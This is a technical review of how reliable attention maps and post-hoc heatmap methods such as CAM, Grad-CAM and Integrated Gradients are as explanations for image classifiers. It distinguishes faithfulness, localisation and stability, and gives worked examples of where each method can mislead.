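# Built-in attention and post-hoc explanation in image classifiers: how their reliability compares

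## Explanations built into a network and explanations computed afterwards

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a probability for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfish" or "pneumonia". The accurate ones are neural networks with millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a picture got its label. Researchers therefore often show the label with a heatmap, a grid of numbers laid over the image that is meant to show how much each part of the image mattered to the prediction.

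A built-in explanation is a heatmap that the network computes and uses to make its prediction. Networks with an attention module, a component that scales the features at each place in the image, produce such heatmaps. A post-hoc explanation is a heatmap produced by a separate procedure that someone runs on a trained network, and the prediction does not depend on it. An explainer is any procedure that produces a heatmap, whether built-in or post-hoc. Many people expect built-in explanations to be more reliable because the network used them to make its prediction. Testing that expectation requires some knowledge of how these networks compute a score and a more precise definition of "reliable".

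### From pixels to a class score

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides a small window of learned weights, the kernel, across its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. The result is a feature map, a grid whose values are high wherever some pattern occurs. Each layer has many kernels and so produces many feature maps, or channels, which the next layer takes as input. The network also shrinks the grid between layers, often by moving the window two steps at a time instead of one (a stride of 2). ResNet-50, a standard network of 50 layers, turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a final grid of 7 by 7 cells, with 2,048 channels. Heatmaps taken from the last layers look soft and blobby because they start out as grids of about this size and are then stretched to cover the image.

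The stretching invites a viewer to take each cell as standing for the patch of image underneath it, which is only roughly right. The receptive field of a cell is the area of the input image that can affect its value. For a plain stack of $L$ layers, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width as

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i ,$$

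where $k_l$ is the kernel width of layer $l$ and $s_i$ the stride of layer $i$. Three layers with kernels of width 3 and stride 1 give a field 7 pixels wide; a stride of 2 in the first layer widens it to 11. For ResNet-50, the code library of Araujo and colleagues lists 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the image, so every cell of the final grid can in principle depend on every pixel.

In practice, pixels near the centre of a cell's receptive field influence it most. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian, because central pixels reach the cell along many more paths. The influential area widens only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full field widens in proportion to that number. Their proof covers simplified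 networks, and they found that training enlarges the influential area. A cell's position is therefore a fair but imperfect guide to where its information came from.

After the last convolutional layer, the network must turn its grid into one score per class. Older designs unrolled the grid into a long list and passed it through fully connected layers, in which each output has a separate weight for each input. *Network In Network* (2013) instead proposed global average pooling, which averages each feature map over all its cells and keeps one number per channel. In ResNet-50, a linear classifier then multiplies the average $F_k$ of each channel $k$ by a learned weight $w_k^c$ for class $c$ and adds up the products to give the class score $S_c$. Finally, the softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

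### Computing a heatmap after training

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, saw that this arrangement yields a heatmap almost for free. Let $f_k(x,y)$ be the value of channel $k$ in cell $(x,y)$ and $Z$ the number of cells. The score is a weighted sum of averages, and the order of the two steps makes no difference:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y), \qquad M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y).$$

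The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map (CAM). Its average is the class score, leaving aside any constant bias term, so the map divides the whole score among the cells.

CAM falls between the two kinds of explanation. An ordinary network averages each feature map and then weights the averages, so it never forms the class map $M_c$, which makes CAM post-hoc. *Soft-CAM* (Berens, 2025) reverses these steps. Its network computes an evidence map for each class and averages it to get the score, so the map is built-in. With a single linear layer and the same weights, the two methods give identical numbers, so when a heatmap is computed is evidently a poor guide to its accuracy.

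CAM's drawback is that it needs a network ending in average pooling and one linear layer. Zhou and colleagues had to strip the fully connected layers from several well-known networks and retrain them, usually at a cost of one or two percentage points of accuracy. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, removes the restriction by replacing the classifier's weights with gradients. The gradient $\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ measures how fast the score $y^c$ of class $c$ would change with the value of channel $k$ at cell $(i,j)$. Grad-CAM averages it over all the cells to get one weight per channel, then adds up the weighted channels:

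$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

The function ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues justified this step by showing that without it, their maps' error rate in locating objects in ImageNet photographs rose from about 60% to 75%. This is a reason to expect tidier maps, but it has no bearing on whether they reflect the network's computation. The step also removes any evidence against the class.

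A 2 by 2 grid with two channels is small enough to compute a map by hand. Suppose the network ends in average pooling and a linear classifier with weight 4 for channel 1 and −2 for channel 2. Each cell has a weight of 1/4 in its channel's average, so the gradient of the class score is 1 everywhere in channel 1 and −0.5 everywhere in channel 2. Averaging the gradients over each channel's cells therefore gives $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = -0.5$.

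| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | 1 × channel 1 − 0.5 × channel 2 | Grad-CAM (after ReLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 |

The channel averages are 2.25 and 1.5, so the class score is 4 × 2.25 − 2 × 1.5 = 6. The fourth column also adds up to 6, so the map before the ReLU accounts for the score exactly. This map equals CAM multiplied by a constant, as Selvaraju and colleagues proved for every network of this form.

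Another network has the same feature maps but passes them to a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for each cell in each channel. In channel 1, the top-left cell has weight 4 and the others 0; in channel 2, the two bottom cells have weight −1 and the top cells 0. The average gradients are again 1 and −0.5, so Grad-CAM returns the same heatmap, brightest at the top right. But the score of 4 is made up of 8 from the top left, −1 from the bottom left and −3 from the bottom right. The top-right cell has zero weight in both channels, so changing its values would not change the score.

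Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this fault and observed it on chest CT scans, where Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for lung findings. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each feature by its own gradient, without averaging, and sums over the channels. On the same network and scan, it highlighted the lungs. In the small example, it gives the correct 8, 0, −1 and −3. They prove that it marks only locations the model used if the network ends in a single fully connected layer and the map comes from the last convolutional layer. The proof applies to cells of the final grid but does not establish which pixels fed those cells, which depends on their receptive fields.

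Other post-hoc methods work on the pixels directly. In *RISE* (2018), Petsiuk, Das and Saenko treat the network as a sealed box: they multiply the image by thousands of random masks (4,000 for the network VGG16, 8,000 for ResNet-50), record the class probability each time, and average the masks using those probabilities as weights. A pixel $\lambda$ thus receives

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda),$$

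where $f(I \odot M_i)$ is the probability for the image under mask $M_i$, $N$ is the number of masks and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the expected value of a mask at a pixel. The pixel scores high if the network tended to stay confident whenever that pixel was visible.

Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, starts at a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, fades in the real image $x$ along a straight line, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

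$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The values add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the network's outputs for the image and for the baseline. A single gradient taken at the image doesn't have this property, and can be zero for a pixel that matters. For example, the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its gradient at $x = 2$ is zero even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output.

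### The case for building the explanation in

Rudin (2018) wrote in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that "explanations must be wrong". She argues that an explanation that matched a model's computation completely would be that computation, and nobody would need the original model. A separate explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere, and its reader cannot tell where. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's outputs can misdescribe how the model produces them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a rule based on race could imitate the predictions fairly well even though the model does not use race. Rudin argues that an inherently interpretable model avoids this problem because it provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what the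 model computes.

Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" was mainly about a second model trained to imitate the first. A heatmap describes much less of the network than such a model does, and a partial description can be accurate. CAM, for example, shows almost nothing about how ResNet-50 computes its features, but it divides the class score among the cells exactly. The claim is therefore too strong for heatmaps, though a heatmap can be wrong with nothing on the map to show it, as in the fully connected network above.

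The other half of the argument is that an explanation the model uses cannot mislead about the model. Rudin's own objection to heatmaps in general also applies to this claim. She shows a photograph of a dog with two attention maps, one for the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and one for the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same, so knowing which parts of an image a network uses does not show how it uses them. This is true of built-in maps as well as post-hoc ones, because a network can multiply its features by a map and then do anything with the product. A bright cell may count for the class or against it, and a later layer may give it no weight. In the limiting case, a map with the value 1 in every cell explains nothing, even though the network uses it.

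So a map does not become an explanation just by being inside the network. Rudin's interpretable models meet a stronger condition, because their form is constrained to make them useful to someone or consistent with domain knowledge. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines a model as interpretable to a person if it uses concepts with the meanings that person gives them, if its output depends on nothing else, and if it combines them in ways the person has time to follow. A heatmap over unnamed features meets none of these conditions merely by feeding into the prediction.

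Researchers also disagree about whether making a model interpretable reduces its accuracy. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, and Barbiero and colleagues call it an artefact of model design, based on experiments with language models. Tan, in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, takes the older view that interpretable models struggle to match deep networks on complex tasks. Tan is referring to linear models, however, and the networks that Zhou and colleagues rebuilt for CAM suggest that a modest constraint on the last layers of an image classifier reduces accuracy only slightly.

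### Three things that "reliable" can mean

Selvaraju and colleagues checked Grad-CAM against occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score changes. Over 2,510 photographs, Grad-CAM's ranking of image locations had a correlation of 0.254 with the occlusion ranking, and CAM's had 0.208. Both correlations are low, and the difference between them can't be attributed to the explainer alone, because CAM needs a network with pooling at the end, so the network changed along with the method. Such tests measure a model-explainer pair, meaning one trained network together with one explainer.

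The occlusion test measures faithfulness, which is how far a heatmap reflects what the network's output depends on. Other tests measure localisation, which is how far a heatmap agrees with the region people have marked as the object or lesion. Others measure stability, either to changes in the input or to the random seed used in training. Input stability is how little the heatmap changes when the image changes slightly and the prediction does not. Seed stability is how similar the heatmaps are when someone retrains the same network from a different random seed. As Tan points out, most evaluation methods address only one property of an explanation, and authors readily report a good result on one as though it covered the rest.

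Faithfulness and localisation differ when a network relies on an object's surroundings, because a heatmap may then miss the object and still describe a flawed network accurately. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises cars partly by the road. An accurate heatmap marks the road, so it scores worse when compared with the car's outline. Sundararajan and colleagues met the same problem with a butterfly on a leaf. They add that they could think of no empirical test that would separate a fault in the model from a fault in the explanation method, or either of these from artefacts of altering the image.

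A heatmap can have any one of the three properties and lack the other two. To see how it could have only faithfulness, suppose a boat classifier relies on water. It uses the patch of water at the bottom left of the photograph if one particular border pixel is lighter than mid-grey, and the patch at the bottom right if that pixel is darker. An explainer that marks whichever patch the network used is perfectly faithful, but it never marks the boat, and changing that pixel by one grey level can move the bright spot across the picture without changing the prediction. Training the network again might also produce a classifier that relies on the sky instead.

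An explainer can score perfectly on localisation without showing what the classifier relies on. For example, a classifier might recognise dogs by their leads, while the explainer ignores the classifier, runs a separate dog detector and highlights a random spot on the dog. The spot is always inside the outline that people drew, so the explainer gets full marks on a test that checks only whether the brightest point falls on the object, even though the spot changes from run to run.

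Stability is the easiest property to achieve on its own. An explainer that returns the same bright disc in the top-left corner for every image and every network is perfectly stable, because changing the picture or the random seed has no effect on the disc. However, the disc contains no information about the network or the object. Moving it to the centre would even earn it some localisation score on photographs of dogs, for example, because people tend to put the dog in the middle.

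## What attention modules in a convolutional network compute

Testing an attention module for faithfulness, localisation or stability requires extracting a heatmap from it, and some modules do not contain one. "Attention" covers several designs in which a small sub-network computes weights from the feature maps and the network multiplies the features by those weights. The designs differ in whether each weight applies to a channel or to a spatial position, and in how much of the signal bypasses the multiplication.

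### Squeeze-and-excitation

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, introduced a module that weights channels only. The "squeeze" averages each feature map $u_c$ over its $H \times W$ cells. The "excitation" passes the list of averages through two small fully connected layers and then a sigmoid, the function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each channel is then multiplied by its own weight:

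$$z_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} u_c(i,j), \qquad s = \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z)\big), \qquad \tilde u_c(i,j) = s_c\,u_c(i,j).$$

The weight $s_c$ has no spatial index. *Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks for Image Segmentation* (2026) writes the same operation as a full grid of weights, in which every cell of a channel holds the same number. A heatmap of one channel's weights would therefore be a single flat colour. A user could list the channels with the highest weights, but the channels are unlabelled and the list would not show locations. Sun, Darbehani and colleagues (2020), in *SAUNet*, a paper on outlining the heart in MRI scans, concede that these modules offer no obvious method of interpretation.

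The module still affects how to interpret other heatmaps from the same network. Because $s_c$ comes from an average over the whole grid, a cell after the module can depend on pixels far outside its convolutional receptive field.

The module's effect on the features varies with depth. Hu and colleagues compared the average weights for photographs of goldfish, pugs, planes and cliffs. The weights were nearly the same for all four classes in the early layers but differed in later layers. In one of the last blocks, most weights were close to 1, so the module left most of the features nearly unchanged.

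### CBAM

Woo, Park and colleagues (2018), in *CBAM*, short for Convolutional Block Attention Module, kept the channel weights and added a weight for each place. The channel step resembles squeeze-and-excitation, except that it uses the maximum of each feature map as well as the average. Multiplying the features by the channel weights gives $F'$. For each cell, the module then takes the average and the maximum of $F'$ across the channels. This produces two grids, and a single convolution with a 7 by 7 kernel turns the pair into one:

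$$M_s = \sigma\big(f^{7\times 7}([\mathrm{AvgPool}(F');\,\mathrm{MaxPool}(F')])\big), \qquad F'' = M_s \otimes F'.$$

Here $\otimes$ denotes element-wise multiplication. The grid $M_s$ is an attention map in the ordinary sense because it has one number between 0 and 1 for each position, shared by all channels.

The attention map has no class index, so Rudin's "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" labels would share a single map. The map changes with the image, but it can't show the evidence for a particular label.

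The 7 by 7 kernel also receives only two numbers for each cell, the average and the maximum across channels. Suppose one cell responds strongly in a channel for fur and another responds equally strongly in a channel for wheels. If their averages and maxima are the same, the kernel cannot distinguish them. So the map can depend on how strongly the features in a cell respond, but not on which features they are. Woo and colleagues also tried a learned combination of channels, which could have made that distinction, but chose the average and maximum because they gave a slightly lower error on ImageNet.

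The attention map has the same resolution as its layer. ResNet-50 has 16 convolutional blocks, so with a module in each block, a single image yields 16 maps: three of 56 by 56 cells, four of 28 by 28, six of 14 by 14 and three of 7 by 7. Nothing in the design identifies any one map as the explanation. The values in the 7 by 7 maps are also hardly local, because a 7 by 7 kernel centred on the middle cell covers all 49 cells.

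### What gets past the multiplication

The blocks of a ResNet have skip connections: each block adds its input $x$ to the output $F(x)$ of its convolutions. Woo and colleagues place their module on the convolution outputs, before the addition. Leaving out the channel weights, a cell of the block's output is

$$y(i,j) = x(i,j) + M_s(i,j)\,F(x)(i,j).$$

Where the attention is 0, $y$ equals $x$, so the features from earlier layers pass unchanged to the next block. The map shows only how much of this block's addition the network keeps at each location, so a dark cell does not mean that the network ignored that location.

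*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) instead appends CBAM after each of the four stages of a ResNet-18. The multiplication then applies to the sum that includes the skip connection, so no features bypass it. Both networks could be called "ResNet with CBAM", but a zero attention weight has a different effect in each. Even when the module follows the whole stage, a zero in one cell does not remove all the information from the pixels beneath it, because neighbouring cells have receptive fields that cover the same pixels.

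Some designs put the bypass into the multiplication itself. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Attention Network for Image Classification*, stacked many modules, each with a side branch that computes a mask $M$ with one value per place and channel. Plain multiplication, $M \cdot F$, made the network perform worse, in part because repeated factors below 1 wear the features down: ten masks with the value 0.5 would leave about a thousandth of the signal. They therefore used

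$$H = (1 + M)\cdot F .$$

When $M$ is near 0, the original features pass through unchanged, and Wang and colleagues write that features can "bypass soft mask branch". Sun and colleagues use the same factor in SAUNet so that attention can amplify a feature but never delete it.

The extra 1 changes how the colours should be interpreted, even though the map looks the same with or without it. The factor runs from 1 to 2, so the brightest place can get at most twice the weight of the darkest, whereas under plain multiplication the ratio has no upper limit. Plotting software can exaggerate the contrast further by stretching the colours between the lowest and highest values, so that a map running from 0.50 to 0.52 fills the whole colour scale.

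### The Attention Branch Network

In CBAM, only the final classification error trains the map. Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues (2018), in *Attention Branch Network*, gave the map a task of its own. They cut an ordinary network in two and insert a branch at the cut. From the features $g$ at that point, the branch computes $K$ feature maps, where $K$ is the number of classes. It uses them twice:

- A 1 by 1 convolution, global average pooling and a softmax turn them into class probabilities, much as in CAM. These probabilities have their own training loss.
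- Another 1 by 1 convolution merges all $K$ maps into one, and a sigmoid brings it between 0 and 1. This is the attention map $M$.

The second half of the network receives $(1+M)\cdot g$ and makes the final prediction. Training minimises $L_{att} + L_{per}$, where $L_{att}$ is the loss for the branch and $L_{per}$ is the loss for the final output.

Such a network produces two kinds of map. The grids that the branch averages into its scores are evidence maps, one for each class, but they account for the branch's prediction, not the final one. The merged map affects the final prediction but no longer separates the classes. The layers after it can also use the scaled features in any way, and the factor $1+M$ does not weaken features even where the map's values are lowest. Fukui and colleagues tested both forms of the multiplication on ResNets of five depths and made $1+M$ their default because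 it was slightly more accurate at most depths, without considering how readable the map was.

In one version, which recognises 40 attributes of a face, such as a pointy nose or earrings, the branch produces a separate map of 14 by 14 cells for each attribute. The network multiplies the features by that map, without first adding 1 to it, before scoring the attribute. This requires a separate pass through the second half of the network for each attribute.

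Fukui and colleagues compare their maps with CAM and Grad-CAM by eye. In a photograph with both a seat belt and an Australian terrier, they judge that CAM and Grad-CAM fail and that their own map succeeds because it highlights each object. That may be an advantage for localisation, but a map that also marks the dog is less useful to someone who wants to know why the network answered "seat belt". The three heatmaps also come from three different networks: a plain ResNet-152 for Grad-CAM, a modified one for CAM, and the branch network for their own.

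### Attention pooling

The modules so far leave the end of the network alone. Attention pooling replaces the average there with a weighted average. Jetley, Lord and colleagues (2018), in *Learn To Pay Attention*, compute a score $c_i$ for the feature vector $\ell_i$ at each of $n$ places, turn the scores into weights with a softmax, and classify the image from the weighted sum alone:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{c_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{c_j}}, \qquad z = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\ell_i .$$

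The weights sum to one, so one location can gain weight only if others lose it. Even on a brain scan without a lesion, the weights across the map must still add up to one, whereas a sigmoid map could stay low everywhere.

Jetley and colleagues offer two ways to compute the scores. Both involve $g$, a summary vector of the whole image that an ordinary network would pass to its classifier:

$$c_i = \langle \ell_i, g\rangle \qquad\text{or}\qquad c_i = \langle u,\, \ell_i + g\rangle ,$$

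where $u$ is a learned vector and the brackets denote the dot product. In the second formula $g$ adds the same amount, $\langle u, g\rangle$, to every place, and a softmax does not change when all its inputs rise together. As written, $g$ cancels out, and one fixed vector $u$ scores every place in every image. Jetley and colleagues themselves liken it to a general concept of "objectness", which suits a map that has no class index. In the first formula $g$ remains, and information from the whole image enters through the weights. A place with almost no weight of its own can then still alter the prediction by shifting weight among the others.

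If the network pools a single layer, only the pooled features reach the classifier. Jetley and colleagues also pooled two or three layers and joined the results, which gives an attention map for each layer at that layer's resolution. In a photograph of a climber, the earliest layer's map highlighted the rock, the middle one the harness and equipment, and the last one the person. When they added their module to a ResNet, accuracy on small photographs fell slightly. They suspected that the skip connections already let selected local features through.

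They measured their maps, which most work on attention modules does not do. They used a threshold to split each map into object and background, then computed the object region's overlap with human-drawn outlines as a percentage of the combined area. Their network with three attention layers scored 48 for airplanes, 61 for cars and 41 for horses, while CAM on its own version of the network scored 10, 20 and 30. The comparison tests localisation, and it varies the network as well as the explanation method.

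### A large weight on a small feature

The same pooling appears in medical imaging. *Weakly supervised deep learning-based intracranial hemorrhage localization* (2021) applies it to bleeding inside the skull and states that the weights represent the importance of each position to the network's decision. The formula does not support this. If a linear classifier with weights $w_c$ follows the pooling, the score of class $c$ divides exactly among the places:

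$$S_c = w_c \cdot z = \sum_i a_i\,(w_c\cdot \ell_i).$$

Each place adds to the score its attention times $w_c \cdot \ell_i$, the amount its features would add at full weight. In an image with two places, suppose the first has attention 0.9 and $w_c \cdot \ell_i = 0.1$, and the second has attention 0.1 and $w_c \cdot \ell_i = 5$. They then add 0.09 and 0.5 to the score. The second place supplies about 85% of the score with a tenth of the attention, but a heatmap of the attention weights would show it as nearly black.

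Reusing these numbers for a module that adds 1 to its map shows how little such a map need change:

| How attention enters | First place (attention 0.9) | Second place (attention 0.1) | Second place's share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 0.1 | 5 | 98% |
| Feature × attention | 0.09 | 0.5 | 85% |
| Feature × (1 + attention) | 0.19 | 5.5 | 97% |

The same attention map would also have to explain a second class's score. Suppose that class has feature contributions of 0.4 at the first location and −1 at the second. Multiplying them by the same attention weights, 0.9 and 0.1, gives 0.36 and −0.1. For this class, the bright location holds all the evidence in favour and the dark location counts against it.

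The first place, the bright one, has a large effect on the score for the first class. It lowers the score by taking weight from the second place, which has the evidence. Removing the first place from the softmax gives the second a weight of 1 and raises the score from 0.59 to 5. Removing the second place instead gives the first a weight of 1, and the score falls from 0.59 to 0.1.

The example with two invented places shows only that this can happen. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) makes the same argument about language models and tests it on BERT, a network for text. BERT gives very large weights to the marker that separates two passages, but the vectors those weights multiply are short, so the marker contributes little. The correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT's weights are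 therefore systematically misleading for a few kinds of token and unrelated to vector length for the rest. These figures can't be applied to image networks, and vector length is only a partial correction, since a long vector may point in a direction that the classifier ignores. Researchers still dispute whether attention weights can count as explanations at all. Some image classifiers avoid this particular fault by using the products of weights and vectors as their map, or by cutting off unselected places completely.

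### How papers present the maps

Papers on attention modules often do not show an attention map. Woo and colleagues illustrated CBAM with Grad-CAM. They computed Grad-CAM heatmaps at the last convolutional outputs of three networks (a plain ResNet-50, one with squeeze-and-excitation, and one with CBAM) and observed that the heatmaps from the CBAM network covered the target objects better. This comparison applies the same explainer to different networks, so it may indicate how CBAM affects a network's features, but it does not show $M_s$, CBAM's spatial attention map.

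*Robust Lightweight Crack Classification for Real-Time UAV Bridge Inspection* (2026) still uses Grad-CAM to investigate "the working mechanism of the attention module" and calls the results attention maps. It cites the neater maps as the reason precision rose from 0.80 to 0.83, but the maps cannot show what caused the rise.

Gupta and Monga (2026), in *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification*, place CBAM directly after the last convolutional layer and describe its spatial attention as locating the tumour and suppressing the skull. However, they show clinicians a Grad-CAM heatmap instead of CBAM's attention map. The heatmap is computed on an 8 by 8 grid at the convolutional layer before CBAM. They judge it by eye and leave a test with and without CBAM to future work.

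The choice of layer has a consequence that follows from the formulas. Suppose average pooling and one linear layer come after the module, and treat the attention weights as constants. The gradient at cell $i$ of channel $k$, taken before the module, is then proportional to $w_k\,M_c(k)\,M_s(i)$, where $M_c(k)$ is the channel's attention weight. Grad-CAM averages this over all cells, which replaces $M_s(i)$ by its mean:

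$$L(i) \propto \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k\,M_c(k)\,A^k(i)\Big).$$

The spatial attention affects the heatmap only as a constant. In the example with two places, such a map would show 0.1 and 5 instead of 0.09 and 0.5. Grad-CAM at the module's output would give the right proportions, because the features there have already been multiplied by the attention weights. In a real network, some gradient also flows through those weights, so the cancellation is not exact, but anyone who wants a post-hoc heatmap to include the module's effect should still compute it after the module.

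In *Interpretable Plant Leaf Disease Detection Using Attention-Enhanced CNN*, Singh, Sharma and Dey (2025) inserted CBAM after each of the five pooling steps of VGG16. This older network has no skip connections, so all the features have to pass through the modules. They show the CBAM maps from all five stages for healthy grape leaves and for leaves with one of three diseases. The maps shrink from 112 by 112 cells at the first stage to 7 by 7 at the last. The paper also shows the results of three post-hoc methods on the same network: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ (a refinement of Grad-CAM), and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the layers and divides it among the inputs at each step.

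Singh and colleagues hold the network fixed and change only the explainer, as a comparison of built-in and post-hoc heatmaps requires. But they don't score the heatmaps from either CBAM or the post-hoc methods for faithfulness, localisation or stability. All the numbers they report, such as 98.87% accuracy on rice leaves, describe the classifier. They prefer LRP because its heatmaps look clearest and least noisy to them, and they plan to make the attention more class-aware in future work.

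## Whether an attention map can be read as an explanation

Reading an attention map as an explanation means going from "the network gave this place a large weight" to "the network chose its answer because of this place". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) takes this step when it credits attention maps with highlighting "decision-driving patches". The step needs four premises:

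1. The network multiplies its features by the map.
2. A larger weight means that a place had more influence in favour of the prediction.
3. The feature at a place stands for the pixels at that place.
4. The prediction fixes the weights, so no other weights would have done as well.

The network's design determines whether the first premise holds. The inference is already weaker when features can also bypass the map, as they do with CBAM in a ResNet block. The other premises depend on what a particular network has learned, and researchers have tested all of them.

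### Bright regions that count against the prediction

When a linear classifier follows attention pooling, each location $i$ contributes $a_i(w_c\cdot\ell_i)$ to the score for class $c$. This contribution can be negative, so the brightest location on the attention map may hold the strongest evidence against the predicted class.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. Their test finds the feature $x^*$ with the largest weight, which may be a word or a region of an image, removes it, and records the change in the probability of the predicted answer $\hat y$:

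$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}.$$

If $\Delta C$ is negative, removing the feature with the largest positive weight raised the probability, so the feature had been lowering it. They call this a violation. They averaged the results over three ways of removing a feature: deleting it, setting its attention to zero, and replacing it with a blank.

One of their tasks was visual question answering, in which a network receives a photograph and a question and chooses among 3,130 answers. The other two columns below are for text tasks.

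| Heatmap | Violations, Yelp reviews | Violations, AG News | Violations, visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with the attention weight. For attention pooling with a linear classifier, it equals $w_c\cdot\ell_i$, so attention times gradient is exactly the contribution $a_i(w_c\cdot\ell_i)$. In deeper networks, the product estimates how much the output would fall if the weight were set to zero. Liu and colleagues used this as one of their three ways of removing a feature, so the method has some advantage on their test. Using only the gradient's magnitude doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output, but it still reduces violations because it changes which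 feature ranks first.

Multiplying attention by the length of the feature vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for BERT, does not solve the problem, because lengths, like attention weights, are never negative. On two of the visual question answering networks, this version had a violation rate of around 40%, about the same as plain attention.

The test counts a rise of any size as a violation, so some of these violations may be trivial. But explanations that failed the test scored nearly the same as those that passed on four common measures of faithfulness, so a good score on one of those measures does not rule out a bright region that counts against the prediction.

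### What a weighted feature contains

The dispute over attention as an explanation began with text classifiers. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that turn each word into a feature vector, pool the vectors by attention and classify the result. They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the size of the gradient at that word and the change in the output when they left the word out.

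Their most useful result for images comes from comparing two versions of the encoder, the part of the network that produces the feature vectors. One was a BiLSTM, which passes information along the sentence in both directions, so the vector for one word can contain information from all the others. The other processed each word separately. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Across seven classification datasets, the average $\tau$ between the attention and gradient rankings ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with the BiLSTM, and from 0.65 to 0.81 with separate encoding.

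Jain and Wallace suggest that the BiLSTM's attention weights apply to vectors that each combine information from the whole text, while the heatmap shows the weights over single words. They admit that gradients are not a gold standard, and that many unimportant words could lower $\tau$ by adding noise. But noise alone is unlikely to explain the low $\tau$, because gradients and the leave-one-out measure generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

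Each cell of ResNet-50's final feature grid can draw on the whole image, as a BiLSTM vector can on the whole text, but it depends mostly on nearby pixels. A convolutional network should therefore fall between the two encoders, as convolutional text encoders do in Jain and Wallace. An attention map from an early layer, where receptive fields are small, is more likely to show where its information came from than one from the last layer.

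Some image classifiers divide the picture into patches and encode each patch separately, so each feature represents the pixels in its own patch. If the attention map of such a classifier is misleading, the cause must be something other than a mismatch between features and pixels.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also asked whether the network could reach the same output with a different attention map. In one negative film review, the network put most of its attention on the word "waste". They found other attention weights that put most of the attention on "was" instead and left the output at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed that output by a median of 0.006.

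They repeated both tests on all their datasets. In the first, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times. In the second, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured this difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights that differed from the originals by nearly the maximum. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes. When the network found diabetes, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words were enough to identify the diagnosis.

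Different attention maps can produce the same score. Suppose three places in an image would add 3, 1 and 2 to a score at full weight. Attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a score of 2. Weights of 0, 0 and 1 also give 2, even though the two maps highlight none of the same places.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to this search. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for each text separately, outside the network that computes them, so they had not shown that a network could produce the alternative maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may be an explanation without being the only one.

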